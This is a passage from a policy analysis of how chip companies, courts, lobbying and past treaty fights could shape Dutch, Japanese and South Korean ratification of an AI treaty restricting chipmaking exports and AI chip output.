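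A smoking case shows how far this power extends. As Morijn and van Vugt recount, the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires effective measures against exposure to smoke, and in 2008 the government banned smoking in cafés except in separate rooms. In 2011 it exempted small cafés without staff, but the Supreme Court struck down the exemption in 2014. The state had argued that courts could not apply the treaty directly because it let governments choose their own measures. The Court replied that this freedom does not matter if the required result is unconditional and precise enough for a judge to apply in the case. By exempting small cafés, the Netherlands had partly withdrawn protection it had already provided.

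An AI treaty might similarly require effective measures to stop chipmaking machines from reaching states outside it. If the government introduced a strict licensing rule and later exempted some of ASML's older machines, a court could set aside the exemption. The treaty would have to be in force for the Netherlands first, so campaigners could not use this argument to hurry ratification. They would also struggle to get a court order for missing legislation, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that judges cannot order parliament to pass a law, even when EU rules require one.

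ASML could also use Article 94, which lets companies invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, including its protections for property and the right to a fair hearing. Besselink and Claes observe that the Convention and EU law often serve as a constitution in Dutch courts. A claim based only on lost sales would probably fail. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights found that Ireland had not violated an airline's property rights by impounding its leased aircraft under sanctions against Yugoslavia. ASML's stronger argument would be that the MIRI council could veto its sales without any court hearing the company. Article 94 does not settle which of two conflicting treaties prevails, so a Dutch judge would probably try to reconcile them, for instance by giving ASML a full hearing on the licence refusal.

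### The F-35 case

Litigation over parts for F-35 fighter jets shows how quickly a court can interrupt exports. The Dutch government allowed deliveries of the parts to Israel from a warehouse in the Netherlands under an open-ended licence issued in 2016. In late 2023 Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued the state because of the war in Gaza. They had no commercial interest in the parts, but Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of a public interest.

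The district court rejected their claim in December 2023. On 12 February 2024 the appeal court in The Hague reversed that decision and gave the state seven days to stop the deliveries. It found a clear risk that Israel would use the jets in serious violations of the laws of war. Because of that risk, EU arms export rules and the Arms Trade Treaty required the government to refuse permission. The judges used international commitments to interpret Dutch export law and did not have to review whether any treaty was constitutional.

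The state appealed, and on 3 October 2025 the Supreme Court held that the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself, because that was the minister's task. But it agreed that the minister had to reconsider the old licence under the correct legal test, and gave him six weeks to do so. The deliveries, already banned for almost twenty months, remained banned in the meantime. In a separate case in November 2025, the appeal court refused to order a general ban on arms exports to Israel and left that choice to the government.

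Under an AI treaty, a campaign group could likewise demand that the minister reconsider an old licence for ASML to service machines abroad. If the minister withdrew the licence, ASML could go to court. In both cases, a judge would be more likely to require a new decision with better reasons than to decide permanently which machines ASML may service. The treaty's drafters could reduce such disputes by stating exactly when a government must refuse a licence and whether it must also withdraw licences it has already granted.

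## How could chip companies and their state backers influence the vote?

Chip companies can lobby ministers while negotiators are still writing the treaty, and members of parliament before they vote. Many politicians would be willing to listen, because all four chipmaking states support their chip industries with public money and three own shares in chip companies.

Nobody can yet observe how companies would lobby on an AI treaty. The closest current case is the MATCH Act, an American bill that would cut ASML's sales to China. Dutch politicians have defended ASML unusually strongly against the bill, but they mainly object that the United States would be making the decision. That objection would be much weaker against a treaty the Netherlands had helped to negotiate.

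### How much the companies sell to China

The companies that sell most to China have the most to lose from a treaty that restricts exports there. The table gives the share of sales each company reports from China. The figures for Tokyo Electron, Samsung and SK hynix are approximate and predate their latest financial year.

| Company | What the share measures | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | All sales, including services | 26% in 2023, 36% in 2024, 29% in 2025 |
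| ASML | Machines only | 29% in 2023, about 40% in 2024, 33% in 2025 |
| Tokyo Electron | All sales | About 44% in the year to March 2024, just over 40% in the year to March 2025 |
| Samsung | Sales of the South Korean parent company, including phones and other electronics | About 25% in 2023, about 31% in 2024 |
| SK hynix | All sales | Roughly 30% in 2023, roughly 25% in 2024 |

ASML's sales to Chinese customers in 2025 were €9.52 billion, or 29.1 percent of its total sales, according to its annual report as quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Some press reports give 33 percent, which is China's share of machine sales alone. IO+ applies that share to ASML's entire revenue of €32.7 billion, which overstates sales to China by more than a billion euros. A Dutch member of parliament made the same mistake in a written question in April 2026. China's yearly shares of all sales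 fit the three-year total of about €27 billion that Digital Pakistan gives for ASML's sales to China.

ASML's dependence on China peaked in 2024, after Chinese factories rushed to buy machines. China accounted for only 19 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, and ASML expects about 20 percent for the whole year. Tokyo Electron still depends on China more than ASML does. If these shares keep falling, the companies will have less to lose from export limits by the time a treaty reaches parliament.

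IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, which would be most of what it sells in China in a year. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. Service fees alone cannot explain a loss that large, since subtracting machine sales from ASML's Chinese total for 2025 leaves about €1.4 billion for services and upgrades, or roughly 4 percent of the company's revenue. Dassen presumably assumed that Chinese factories would stop buying machines that ASML was not allowed to maintain.

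Samsung and SK hynix are more exposed than their sales suggest, because they also manufacture in China. By most industry estimates, Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes more than a third of the company's flash memory. SK hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM, the working memory of computers, in Wuxi, and has a flash memory plant in Dalian. These factories need foreign machines, and since the end of 2025 the United States has approved American equipment for them one year at a time instead of indefinitely. If South Korea joined an AI treaty and China did not, a machine sent to Samsung's own factory in Xi'an would be an export to a state outside the treaty.

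### Would the companies oppose a treaty?

Whether a company opposed a treaty would depend on what the treaty restricted and whether China accepted the same limits. The effects in this table are inferences from what the companies sell.

| Design | ASML and Tokyo Electron | Samsung and SK hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Export limits on China | Lose sales and face stronger Chinese competitors later | Face weaker Chinese competitors, but could have trouble equipping their own factories in China |
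| Equal limits that bind China too | Could keep some Chinese customers, but sell to fewer new advanced factories everywhere | Could keep their Chinese factories running under inspection |
| Worldwide cap on AI chips | Sell fewer of their most advanced machines | Sell less high-bandwidth memory, perhaps at a higher price |

ASML and Tokyo Electron would fight hardest against export limits aimed only at China. Dassen said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of rival technology. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the broker Bernstein, quoted in the Hindustan Times article, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead.

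The Korean memory makers might quietly welcome the same limits. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* reports that China can build only about five DUV machines a year on its own. If its ASML machines wore out, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC would struggle to expand, and Samsung and SK hynix could win their customers. CXMT is already a serious competitor. In September 2026 it began mass-producing an advanced generation of DRAM without EUV machines.

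If a treaty bound China equally, ASML could no longer argue that restrictions hand its market to Chinese toolmakers, because they would face the same restrictions. Beijing would also have little reason to retaliate against a rule it had accepted. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type used in cars and consumer electronics. ASML might keep selling machines to the factories that make these chips if inspectors could confirm what the factories produced. ASML would surely lobby for something simpler than the MIRI draft's sale-by-sale approval, such as standing approval for factories that make only older chips.

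A worldwide cap on AI chips would hurt SK hynix most, however little it sold to China. Most high-bandwidth memory goes into AI processors, and American customers accounted for over 60 percent of SK hynix's sales in 2024. The World Semiconductor Council (2026), an industry body, reports that global chip sales rose by 26.2 percent in 2025 to $795.6 billion. AI was the main reason, and memory chip sales rose by 39 percent. A cap far below current production would end that growth. SK hynix could switch some production back to ordinary DRAM, which is now scarce, but the extra supply would lower the price of all its DRAM.

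A looser cap might suit the memory makers. When governments limit an industry's output and divide the allowance among existing producers, prices rise and those producers keep the gain. Japanese chipmakers earned large profits in a similar way after Japan and the United States agreed on minimum prices for memory chips in 1986. If an AI treaty froze output of high-bandwidth memory at its current level and divided it among SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, it would protect all three from new competitors. They would then have more reason to lobby over the cap's level and their shares than against the treaty itself.

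Companies have supported restrictive treaties before. DuPont, the largest maker of the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, backed international limits in 1986, a year before governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It was working on substitutes and preferred a global rule to one that bound only American companies. In 1997 the American chemical industry campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because the convention restricts trade with states that stay out. ASML could likewise prefer a treaty if the alternative was a series of American laws. SK hynix would find a treaty harder to support, because it has no substitute for high-bandwidth memory that earns as much.

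### How companies could reach politicians

Officials who write rules about chipmaking need the industry's expertise, and the World Semiconductor Council's statement of June 2026 shows how the industry uses it. The council accepts the Kigali Amendment, which phases down certain greenhouse gases under the Montreal Protocol, but asks governments to keep exempting the gases that chipmakers cannot yet replace. American law already reserves an allowance for these gases. Companies are also building models to estimate how much PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals, escapes from their factories. The council wants regulators to allow time for this work, and officials who later set limits may well rely on these models.

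The same expertise would matter most in writing an AI treaty's definitions. Negotiators might want to allow machines for car chips and restrict those that can make AI processors, and no one could advise them better than ASML on how to distinguish the two. The company's advice could be accurate and still favour its own products. Companies could also use the council to agree on a joint position with their Chinese counterparts. Executives of TSMC and Samsung led the Taiwanese and South Korean delegations in 2026. There is no sign that the council has taken a position on an AI treaty.

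Companies can also threaten to invest elsewhere. In early 2024 ASML complained that plans to restrict foreign students and skilled migrants would make recruitment harder, and its chief executive said the company would grow in other countries if it could not grow in the Netherlands. In March the cabinet promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, technical education and the power grid around Eindhoven. Ministers presented the package as a way to keep ASML, though overcrowding in the region was another reason for the money. A few weeks later ASML and the city announced plans for a large new site there.

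The threat would be less convincing against a treaty. ASML would face the same rules in any other member state, and outside the treaty it could lose access to its suppliers and best customers. It might still move some research to whichever member interpreted the rules most leniently.

How much regional jobs matter depends partly on the electoral system. All 150 members of the Dutch lower house represent the whole country, so none holds a seat that depends on voters in Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters. South Korea elects 254 of its 300 legislators in single-seat districts, and Japan elects 289 of the 465 members of its lower house that way. The member for Icheon, where SK hynix is based, would risk losing the seat by voting for a cap on memory chips. Regional pressure would probably be stronger on South Korean legislators than on Dutch ones.

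The best evidence on lobbying comes from the United States, where companies must disclose what they spend. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Nvidia led a successful campaign in 2025, with White House support, to remove a bill on AI chip exports from the annual defence act. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

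The most serious documented case in a chipmaking state involves Samsung. In 2015 South Korea's National Pension Service voted its shares in favour of a merger that strengthened the Lee family's control of the group. Courts later convicted a former welfare minister of pressing the fund to support the merger, and Lee Jae-yong, the head of Samsung, of bribing President Park Geun-hye. Lee received a pardon in 2022 and was acquitted of separate fraud charges over the merger in 2025. The case shows that a Korean government has used a public shareholding to help a chip company's owners, though it did not concern a treaty.

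Finally, companies can warn that China will retaliate. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its first controls on DUV machines, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that Beijing might cut off minerals needed for cars if Japan tightened its chip controls. Members of parliament could therefore hear this warning from companies that employ far more people than the toolmakers do.

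China has also issued a decree against foreign laws that apply outside their own territory. According to *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), the Dutch trade minister's answers to parliament in June, China plans to list foreign organisations that help enforce such laws. ASML could be listed for obeying the MATCH Act, but it would have much less to fear from obeying a treaty that China had joined.

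### The MATCH Act in The Hague

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April, eleven days after a similar bill in the House of Representatives. The bill is partly about AI. The House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) begins by stating that applications such as AI are transforming military affairs and the balance of power.

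According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill would ban exports of DUV machines to all of China and place special restrictions on five Chinese chip companies. Allies would have a limited time to adopt equivalent rules before the United States imposed its own on their companies. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill, they would have 150 days under the Senate text, with one possible extension of up to 90 days, and 240 days under the House text.

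The Dutch government lobbied against the bill for months. Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June to see the commerce secretary and members of Congress (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). By 18 November the government was calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

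Parliament debated the bill on 26 November. Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma called it a matter of national interest and had broad support in the chamber. He accused the United States of a double standard for restricting its allies' machines while sending its own very advanced AI chips to China. He wanted the EU to work out quickly how it could protect itself against the law. He said the Netherlands could not let the bill pass in silence, but he did not commit to any countermeasure. Based on his talks with Chinese ministers, he did not expect China to retaliate against the Netherlands, because it understood that the decision was the United States' to make.

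Members from very different parties wanted to go further. Mpanzu Bamenga of D66, the prime minister's liberal party, lives in Eindhoven. He proposed a motion asking the cabinet to press the European Commission for a joint public rejection of the bill, according to Omroep Brabant's *Tweede Kamer wil Amerikaanse maatregelen tegen ASML van tafel krijgen*. Hoogeveen of the right-wing party JA21 proposed that the lower house itself call on Congress not to pass the bill in its current form. It did so the same day, as Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) reported.

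A week later the chamber's trade committee wrote to Congress, an unusual step for a parliament. Its members warned that the bill would replace partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026).

American lawmakers moved in the opposite direction. On 3 December, the day Nieuws.nl reported the letter, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to put the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and Sjoerdsma had already told parliament that this one was unlikely to fail.

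The toolmakers did win one concession. The bill would let them service restricted machines in China with American permission, whereas an earlier version would have banned it. In early December, Congress had not yet published the final text, and Sjoerdsma expected the vote around the middle of the month. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

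### Lost sales or orders from Washington?

If Dutch politicians object mainly to lost sales, they would probably object to an AI treaty that cost ASML the same sales. But if they object to the United States making the decision, they would have less reason to oppose a treaty that their own government had negotiated and their parliament could reject.

Most of what they say points to the second motive. In April, Hoogeveen asked what the bill would mean for ASML, its suppliers and jobs. In his reply, the minister first opposed American law applying abroad and then discussed lost revenue (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). He added that the Netherlands generally shares its partners' security concerns and tries to agree on export controls with as many countries as possible. Bamenga likewise argued that the Dutch, not the Americans, should decide on Dutch national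 security. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times.

Whatever their motives, Dutch politicians have good reason to talk about sovereignty, because defending it sounds better than defending sales to Chinese chipmakers. The government's actions are therefore stronger evidence than its statements. Since 2019 it has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. It introduced controls on DUV machines in 2023 and extended them in 2024 to two older models that had previously needed an American licence. Each time it acted under American pressure, and ASML lost sales or had to seek Dutch permission for them. The government seems able to accept losses when the final decision is formally its own.

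Some of the Dutch objections would still apply to a treaty. Sjoerdsma also thinks the restrictions go too far. Under the policy he described in May, officials treat all countries alike and judge each export application separately, so that export control never becomes a general ban. The MATCH Act would have them refuse nearly every application for China. A treaty that banned sales to all non-members would similarly break with Dutch policy, though the government might accept that in exchange for binding limits on everyone else. If those limits also covered American AI chips, Sjoerdsma could no longer complain of a double standard.

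Members who object on sovereignty grounds to American control over ASML would probably also object to a treaty that, like the MIRI draft, let the United States and China decide on the company's sales. Negotiators could reduce the problem by letting Dutch officials keep issuing the export licences under agreed criteria and giving the chipmaking states a vote on changes to those criteria.

The dispute shows that parties across the political spectrum will unite quickly behind ASML, and the company could hope for the same response to a treaty it disliked. But we can't infer from it how the lower house would vote on a treaty, because a motion and a letter required little of the members, and nobody asked them to weigh ASML's sales against the danger from AI.

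### What the governments own

Governments have stakes of their own in the industry, and different treaty rules would threaten different stakes.

| State | Public stake | Rule that would threaten it most |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The National Pension Service holds roughly 7 to 8% of both Samsung and SK hynix | A cap on high-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | A state-backed fund owns JSR, and the government is a major shareholder in Rapidus | Limits on new advanced factories |
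| Taiwan | The National Development Fund holds about 6% of TSMC | A cap on AI processors |
| Netherlands | €2.5 billion for the Eindhoven region, but no shares in ASML | Limits on sales of chipmaking machines |

The Korean stake would probably get the most attention in a public debate. The pension fund invests for most of the working population, and Samsung and SK hynix are the two largest companies on the Seoul stock exchange. Opponents of a memory cap could tell voters that the cap would cut their pensions. The claim would have some basis, but it would be exaggerated because the fund also holds foreign shares and bonds.

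Japan bought JSR, which makes the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography, for about ¥900 billion in 2024 to strengthen an industry in which it already leads. Rapidus, founded in 2022 to bring the most advanced chipmaking back to Japan, is a much riskier investment. It plans to start mass production in Hokkaido in 2027. The state provides most of the company's money and holds a special share that lets it veto important decisions.

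A treaty that froze the number of advanced chip factories could stop Rapidus before it earned anything. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could stop the company by refusing a single shipment of lithography machines. A Japanese government that had spent well over a trillion yen on the company would almost certainly demand a guarantee for Rapidus before asking the Diet to approve the treaty.

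Taiwan's National Development Fund was one of TSMC's founding investors in 1987 and still has a seat on the board. TSMC's dividends help pay for the fund's other investments, so a cap on AI processors would also reduce the money available to other Taiwanese industries.

The Dutch state owns no ASML shares, but ministers regard the chip industry as vital. Ministers including those for the economy, education, foreign trade and defence listed its importance for the power supply, medical equipment, AI and weapons in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken* (2025). Parliament watches the spending closely. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025) records a lower-house committee questioning the economy minister in September 2025 about the Eindhoven investments and a national plan to train chip workers.

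### What happened at Nexperia

The Dutch state can take control of important decisions at a chip company without owning any of it. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act to block decisions that could move Nexperia's technology or production out of Europe. A week later, an Amsterdam court separately suspended the company's Chinese chief executive.

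China responded on 4 October by banning exports of Nexperia chips. The company made most of its chips in Europe but sent them to China for packaging, so carmakers around the world soon ran short. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. China began to allow some exports again in November, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order, calling the suspension a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in place, and the dispute between the European and Chinese parts of Nexperia continued.

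Karremans's intervention suggests that a Dutch government could make ASML comply with a treaty without buying shares in it, though the government would need a suitable law. China's response gives members of parliament an example of how retaliation can harm industries that have nothing to do with AI. ASML could point to this example and ask members what would happen to Dutch and German factories if China objected to the treaty.

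### Does ownership make a government more protective?

State-held stakes in Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC add little to the motive South Korea and Taiwan already have to resist a treaty that would reduce the companies' profits, because both governments tax those profits. South Korea's main corporate tax rate is about 25 percent, and Taiwan's is 20 percent. Tax breaks lower what the companies pay, but the two governments would still probably lose more in tax than their funds would lose on holdings of 6 to 8 percent. The Netherlands also taxes ASML's profits, and its politicians have protected the company as eagerly as a shareholder would.

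Japan's stakes matter more because they are larger. Rapidus is a political project as well as an investment, and ministers who let a treaty close it would have to admit that the public had lost its money. JSR might be easier to deal with because a state-backed fund owns it, so the government could let it lose foreign customers without having to compensate private shareholders.

Owning shares does not otherwise make it easier for a state to compensate the losers, because the money has to come from the budget. The Korean pension fund, for example, is supposed to invest for its members and could not properly use their savings to rescue SK hynix. To compensate ASML, the Dutch government would also have to satisfy EU state aid rules.

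The Dutch government would struggle to fund compensation for ASML in any case. ASML's operating income was about €11 billion in 2025, so Dassen's estimate for a full servicing ban implies a loss of nearly €2 billion a year. The entire Eindhoven programme, which runs until 2030, is worth only €2.5 billion. A Dutch cabinet is unlikely to cover ASML's loss every year, especially as most of the company's shareholders live abroad. Helping its workers and smaller suppliers in the region would cost far less and would probably win more votes in parliament.

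## What do earlier ratifications in the three parliaments show?

The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean parliaments have never voted on a treaty that restricted their chip industries. They have voted on trade agreements that threatened other domestic producers, mostly farmers, and some of those votes were very close or ended in chaos. The governments won the four best-known fights, which took from ten months to more than five years.

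### The Trans-Pacific Partnership in Japan

Twelve countries, including Japan and the United States, signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) on 4 February 2016. The Japanese government sent it to the Diet in March, with a single bill amending eleven laws. Opponents feared for Japan's farmers, and in 2013 Diet committees had demanded protection for five groups of products, including rice, beef and pork. According to 民進党 (2017), a report by the opposition Democratic Party, ministers handed over their negotiating records with everything blacked out. After a public outcry, the ministers gave up on winning approval that spring, and the Diet carried the treaty over to a later session.

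The debate resumed in October. The government had promised to protect rice farmers by buying as much rice for its stockpile as the agreement added in imports, but a scandal over false prices for imported rice cast doubt on its claim that farmers would lose nothing. On 4 November the governing coalition pushed the treaty through a special committee while opposition members mobbed the chairman, The Japan Times (2016) reported. The full lower house approved it on 10 November, two days after Americans elected Donald Trump, who had promised to leave the agreement. The coalition and the smaller Nippon Ishin party voted in favour, the Communists voted against and three other parties walked out, according to Japan Press Weekly's *TPP ratification bill forced through Lower House* (2016).

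The upper house approved the treaty on 9 December, just before the lower house's decision would have prevailed without upper house approval. Nobuteru Ishihara, the Liberal Democratic Party minister responsible for the agreement, said the debate totalled more than 130 hours. The debate did not change the result, because Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's party had an ample majority in both houses, as Kurtenbach of the Associated Press noted.

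On 20 January 2017, Japan's Liberal Democratic Party government notified New Zealand, which kept the treaty's records, that it had ratified the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP). Trump withdrew the United States three days later. The TPP could not enter into force without the United States because of the size of the American economy, so the other eleven countries had to negotiate a replacement.

### KORUS in South Korea

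South Korea and the United States signed their trade agreement, KORUS, on 30 June 2007, under South Korea's liberal president, Roh Moo-hyun. His conservative successor, Lee Myung-bak, agreed in 2008 to lift a ban on American beef to make KORUS more acceptable to the US Congress. Huge protests forced the two governments to renegotiate the beef deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed U.S.-South Korea Free Trade* (2010).

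The United States and South Korea also changed KORUS in December 2010, mainly to satisfy American carmakers. The changes won over the three Detroit manufacturers and the main car workers' union. But according to WTO Center's *Investor Dispute Clause Holds Up KORUS FTA* (2011), South Korea's liberal opposition, by then called the Democratic Party, said the agreement now favoured the United States and demanded more aid for farmers, traders and small firms.

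The opposition then concentrated on a clause that let American investors take the Korean government to international arbitration instead of a Korean court. Kim points out in *How a Shift in South Korean Attitudes and Electoral Politics May Trip* that the clause had been in the text since 2007 and that Roh and his party had approved it. He attributes the change partly to the 2008 financial crisis, which had discredited free-market policies, and partly to elections due in 2012. More than half of South Koreans supported the agreement in nearly every survey, but in most surveys fewer than half wanted the Assembly to ratify it.

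President Lee's Grand National Party held 169 of 295 seats, but minority parties kept the US trade treaty in a subcommittee from June 2011, according to Barnes Richardson's *South Korea Passes KORUS FTA* (2011). In mid-November Lee offered to seek new talks on the investor clause within three months of the treaty taking effect. The opposition Democrats wanted a written commitment from Washington first.

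On 22 November the Grand National Party called a plenary session without warning. An opposition member set off tear gas in front of the Speaker's chair, and minutes later the Assembly approved KORUS by 151 to 7, with 12 abstentions. It passed more than a dozen implementing bills the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-South Korea Free Trade Agreement (KORUS FTA)*. The agreement entered into force on 15 March 2012. Several leading Democrats campaigned that year to renegotiate it, but the conservatives won both national elections.

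### The Ukraine agreement in the Netherlands

In 2015, both Dutch chambers comfortably approved the EU's 2014 association agreement with Ukraine, a mixed agreement on trade and political cooperation. The Christian Democratic senator Ben Knapen said in 2017 that this approval had been to some extent a routine matter, according to the Eerste Kamer's record of the debate.

A new law then let citizens demand an advisory referendum on acts that parliament had already passed. On 6 April 2016, 61 percent of voters rejected the agreement, on a turnout of 32 percent. Two weeks later the lower house voted 76 to 71 against a motion to withdraw Dutch support at once, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch government wins time to renegotiate Ukraine treaty in narrow vote* (2016). Prime Minister Mark Rutte had argued that Brussels would make no concessions to him after a formal withdrawal.

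In December 2016 he persuaded the other EU leaders to adopt a decision on how to interpret the agreement. The decision stated that the agreement did not make Ukraine a candidate for EU membership, oblige EU countries to defend it or give Ukrainians the right to live and work in the EU. The text of the agreement stayed the same, so no other state had to ratify it again.

The lower house accepted this solution by 89 votes to 55 in February 2017, according to the Eerste Kamer (2017). The Christian Democrats and the smaller ChristenUnie, which had supported the agreement in 2015, now voted against. The parties in favour held only 35 of the 75 Senate seats, so Rutte needed some senators to break with their party's line in the lower house. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch senate approves Ukraine treaty; Brussels welcomes ‘important signal’* (2017) reports that enough did so on 30 May, including nine of the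 twelve Christian Democrats. The agreement entered into force that September.

Parliament abolished advisory referendums in 2018, so opponents of an AI treaty could not force one under current law.

### CETA in the Netherlands

Lilianne Ploumen of the Labour Party was the Dutch trade minister when the EU, its member states and Canada signed CETA on 30 October 2016. When the lower house voted on the agreement on 18 February 2020, she was an ordinary member and voted against it.

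ChristenUnie moved in the opposite direction. In its 2017 manifesto, it had wanted to keep food and farming out of a similar agreement with the United States, but it then joined the cabinet and cast the deciding votes for CETA. Trade minister Sigrid Kaag promised to press for stricter checks on Canadian food exporters but warned that Canada would have to agree, according to *Toezeggingen minister Kaag brengen CETA stap dichterbij Kamermeerderheid*, a report in the dairy publication Melkvee. The lower house approved CETA by 72 votes to 69.

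The Tweede Kamer first rejected an amendment that would have required a two-thirds majority. The amendment's sponsors objected that joint committees of EU and Canadian representatives could make binding decisions without further ratification or effective parliamentary control, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Overzicht van stemmingen in de Tweede Kamer* (2020). Members could make the same objection to the council in the MIRI draft. The vote suggests that such a body would not automatically require a two-thirds majority, but the precedent is imperfect because the committees can decide nothing unless the EU agrees, while the Netherlands would have no seat on the MIRI council.

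The coalition was six votes short in the Senate, according to Pig Business' *Tweede Kamer stemt in met CETA*, and the bill waited there for more than two years. The Senate approved it on 12 July 2022 by 40 votes to 35, and the votes of Labour's six senators were decisive. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and Ruud Koole, speaking for Labour, said that CETA contributed to a strong Europe in an unstable world and that a new complaints mechanism strengthened the position of unions and campaign groups (Eerste Kamer, *Stemming Goedkeuring Brede Economische en Handelsovereenkomst tussen Canada en de Europese Unie*, 2022).

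CETA was still being applied only provisionally in March 2026, according to the French foreign ministry's *A focus on the EU-Canada Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA)* (2025). The EU and Canada have applied most of it this way since September 2017, but not the investment court that many Dutch opponents attacked. Canada can fully ratify only after all 27 EU member states have, and only 17 had done so by the end of August 2025, according to HillNotes (2025), a publication of the Canadian parliament's library. Hurrelmann (2023), a political scientist at Carleton University, thinks CETA may never fully enter into force.

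### Three arms-control treaties

Arms-control treaties have caused much less trouble. The table shows when each state ratified three of them and how long that took from signature, to the nearest month. All three states signed each treaty within days of its opening.

| Treaty | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (January 1993) | June 1995, 30 months | September 1995, 32 months | April 1997, 51 months |
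| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (September 1996) | March 1999, 30 months | July 1997, 9 months | September 1999, 36 months |
| Arms Trade Treaty (June 2013) | December 2014, 18 months | May 2014, 11 months | November 2016, 42 months |

None of these ratifications led to a fight like the one over KORUS, but some were almost as slow. South Korea took 51 months to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, compared with 53 months from signature to the Assembly's vote for KORUS. The United States caused part of the KORUS delay, since Congress did not approve the agreement until October 2011. South Korea ratified the convention one day before it entered into force, which suggests that the government was working to that deadline and had little reason to hurry before then.

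The bitter dispute over the TPP barely delayed its ratification in Japan. The government completed the whole process in less than a year, about as long as it took to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty.

Dutch disputes took much longer to settle. Final approval came 35 months after signature for the Ukraine agreement and 68 months for CETA. Parliament was responsible for only part of the delay. The Council of State gave its opinion on CETA only in November 2018, two years after the signing, according to a government document published by the Eerste Kamer.

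### How typical are the famous fights?

Most treaties get no attention, so well-known cases such as KORUS, which people remember for the tear gas, make ratification look much riskier than it usually is. Neither Dutch chamber rejected a treaty between 2012 and 2022, and Japan's main opposition party supported most of the treaties before the Diet in 2017.

Very similar treaties can have very different receptions. South Korea's trade agreement with the EU followed the model of KORUS and, according to Kim, arguably opened some industries further. The Assembly approved it in May 2011 without a major incident, and the Democratic Party merely abstained. Kim argues that the reception differed because South Korea depends more on the United States than on the EU, which makes any concession to Washington more sensitive.

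On the day the Dutch Senate narrowly approved CETA, it also approved a political partnership agreement with Canada, which only two parties opposed (Eerste Kamer's *Stemming Goedkeuring Strategische partnerschapsovereenkomst tussen de Europese Unie en Canada* (2022)). It approved Finland and Sweden's accession to NATO the same day, with one party against (Eerste Kamer's *Stemming Goedkeuring Protocollen Noord-Atlantisch Verdrag* (2022)).

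Counting only agreements that reached a vote has the opposite bias, because a government can avoid a vote it expects to lose. After Dutch voters rejected the proposed EU constitution in a 2005 referendum, the cabinet withdrew its bill to approve it. Taiwan's services agreement with China also failed without a final vote. All four trade agreements discussed above reached a final vote, so they show how governments win ratification but reveal little about how often they give up.

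### Which group would an AI treaty join?

An AI treaty could plausibly pass with little controversy. Its purpose would be security, as with the arms-control treaties. All three parliaments accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also regulates a technology with many civilian uses and sends international inspectors into private factories. Chip companies employ far fewer voters than farming does, and few people could judge the technical details. If the treaty followed a serious AI accident, members of parliament might compete to show that they were acting.

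But arms control has required these three states to give up very little. None of them was testing nuclear weapons, and their chemical companies could keep making nearly everything they sold. An AI treaty that capped memory chip production would reduce the income of South Korea's largest companies, in an industry that most voters see as a national success.

An AI treaty would also have few business supporters. Exporters lobbied for the trade agreements, which gave governments allies against the farmers. Apart from memory makers hoping for a favourable quota, it is hard to name an industry that would campaign for a limit on AI chips. Everyone would share the main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, and people seldom lobby hard for benefits shared that widely.

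The disputes over KORUS and CETA were also about who would make decisions. Opponents of both agreements objected to the investor tribunals, and Dutch opponents of CETA also objected to its joint committees. The MIRI council's veto over ordinary commercial sales would be much easier to argue against.

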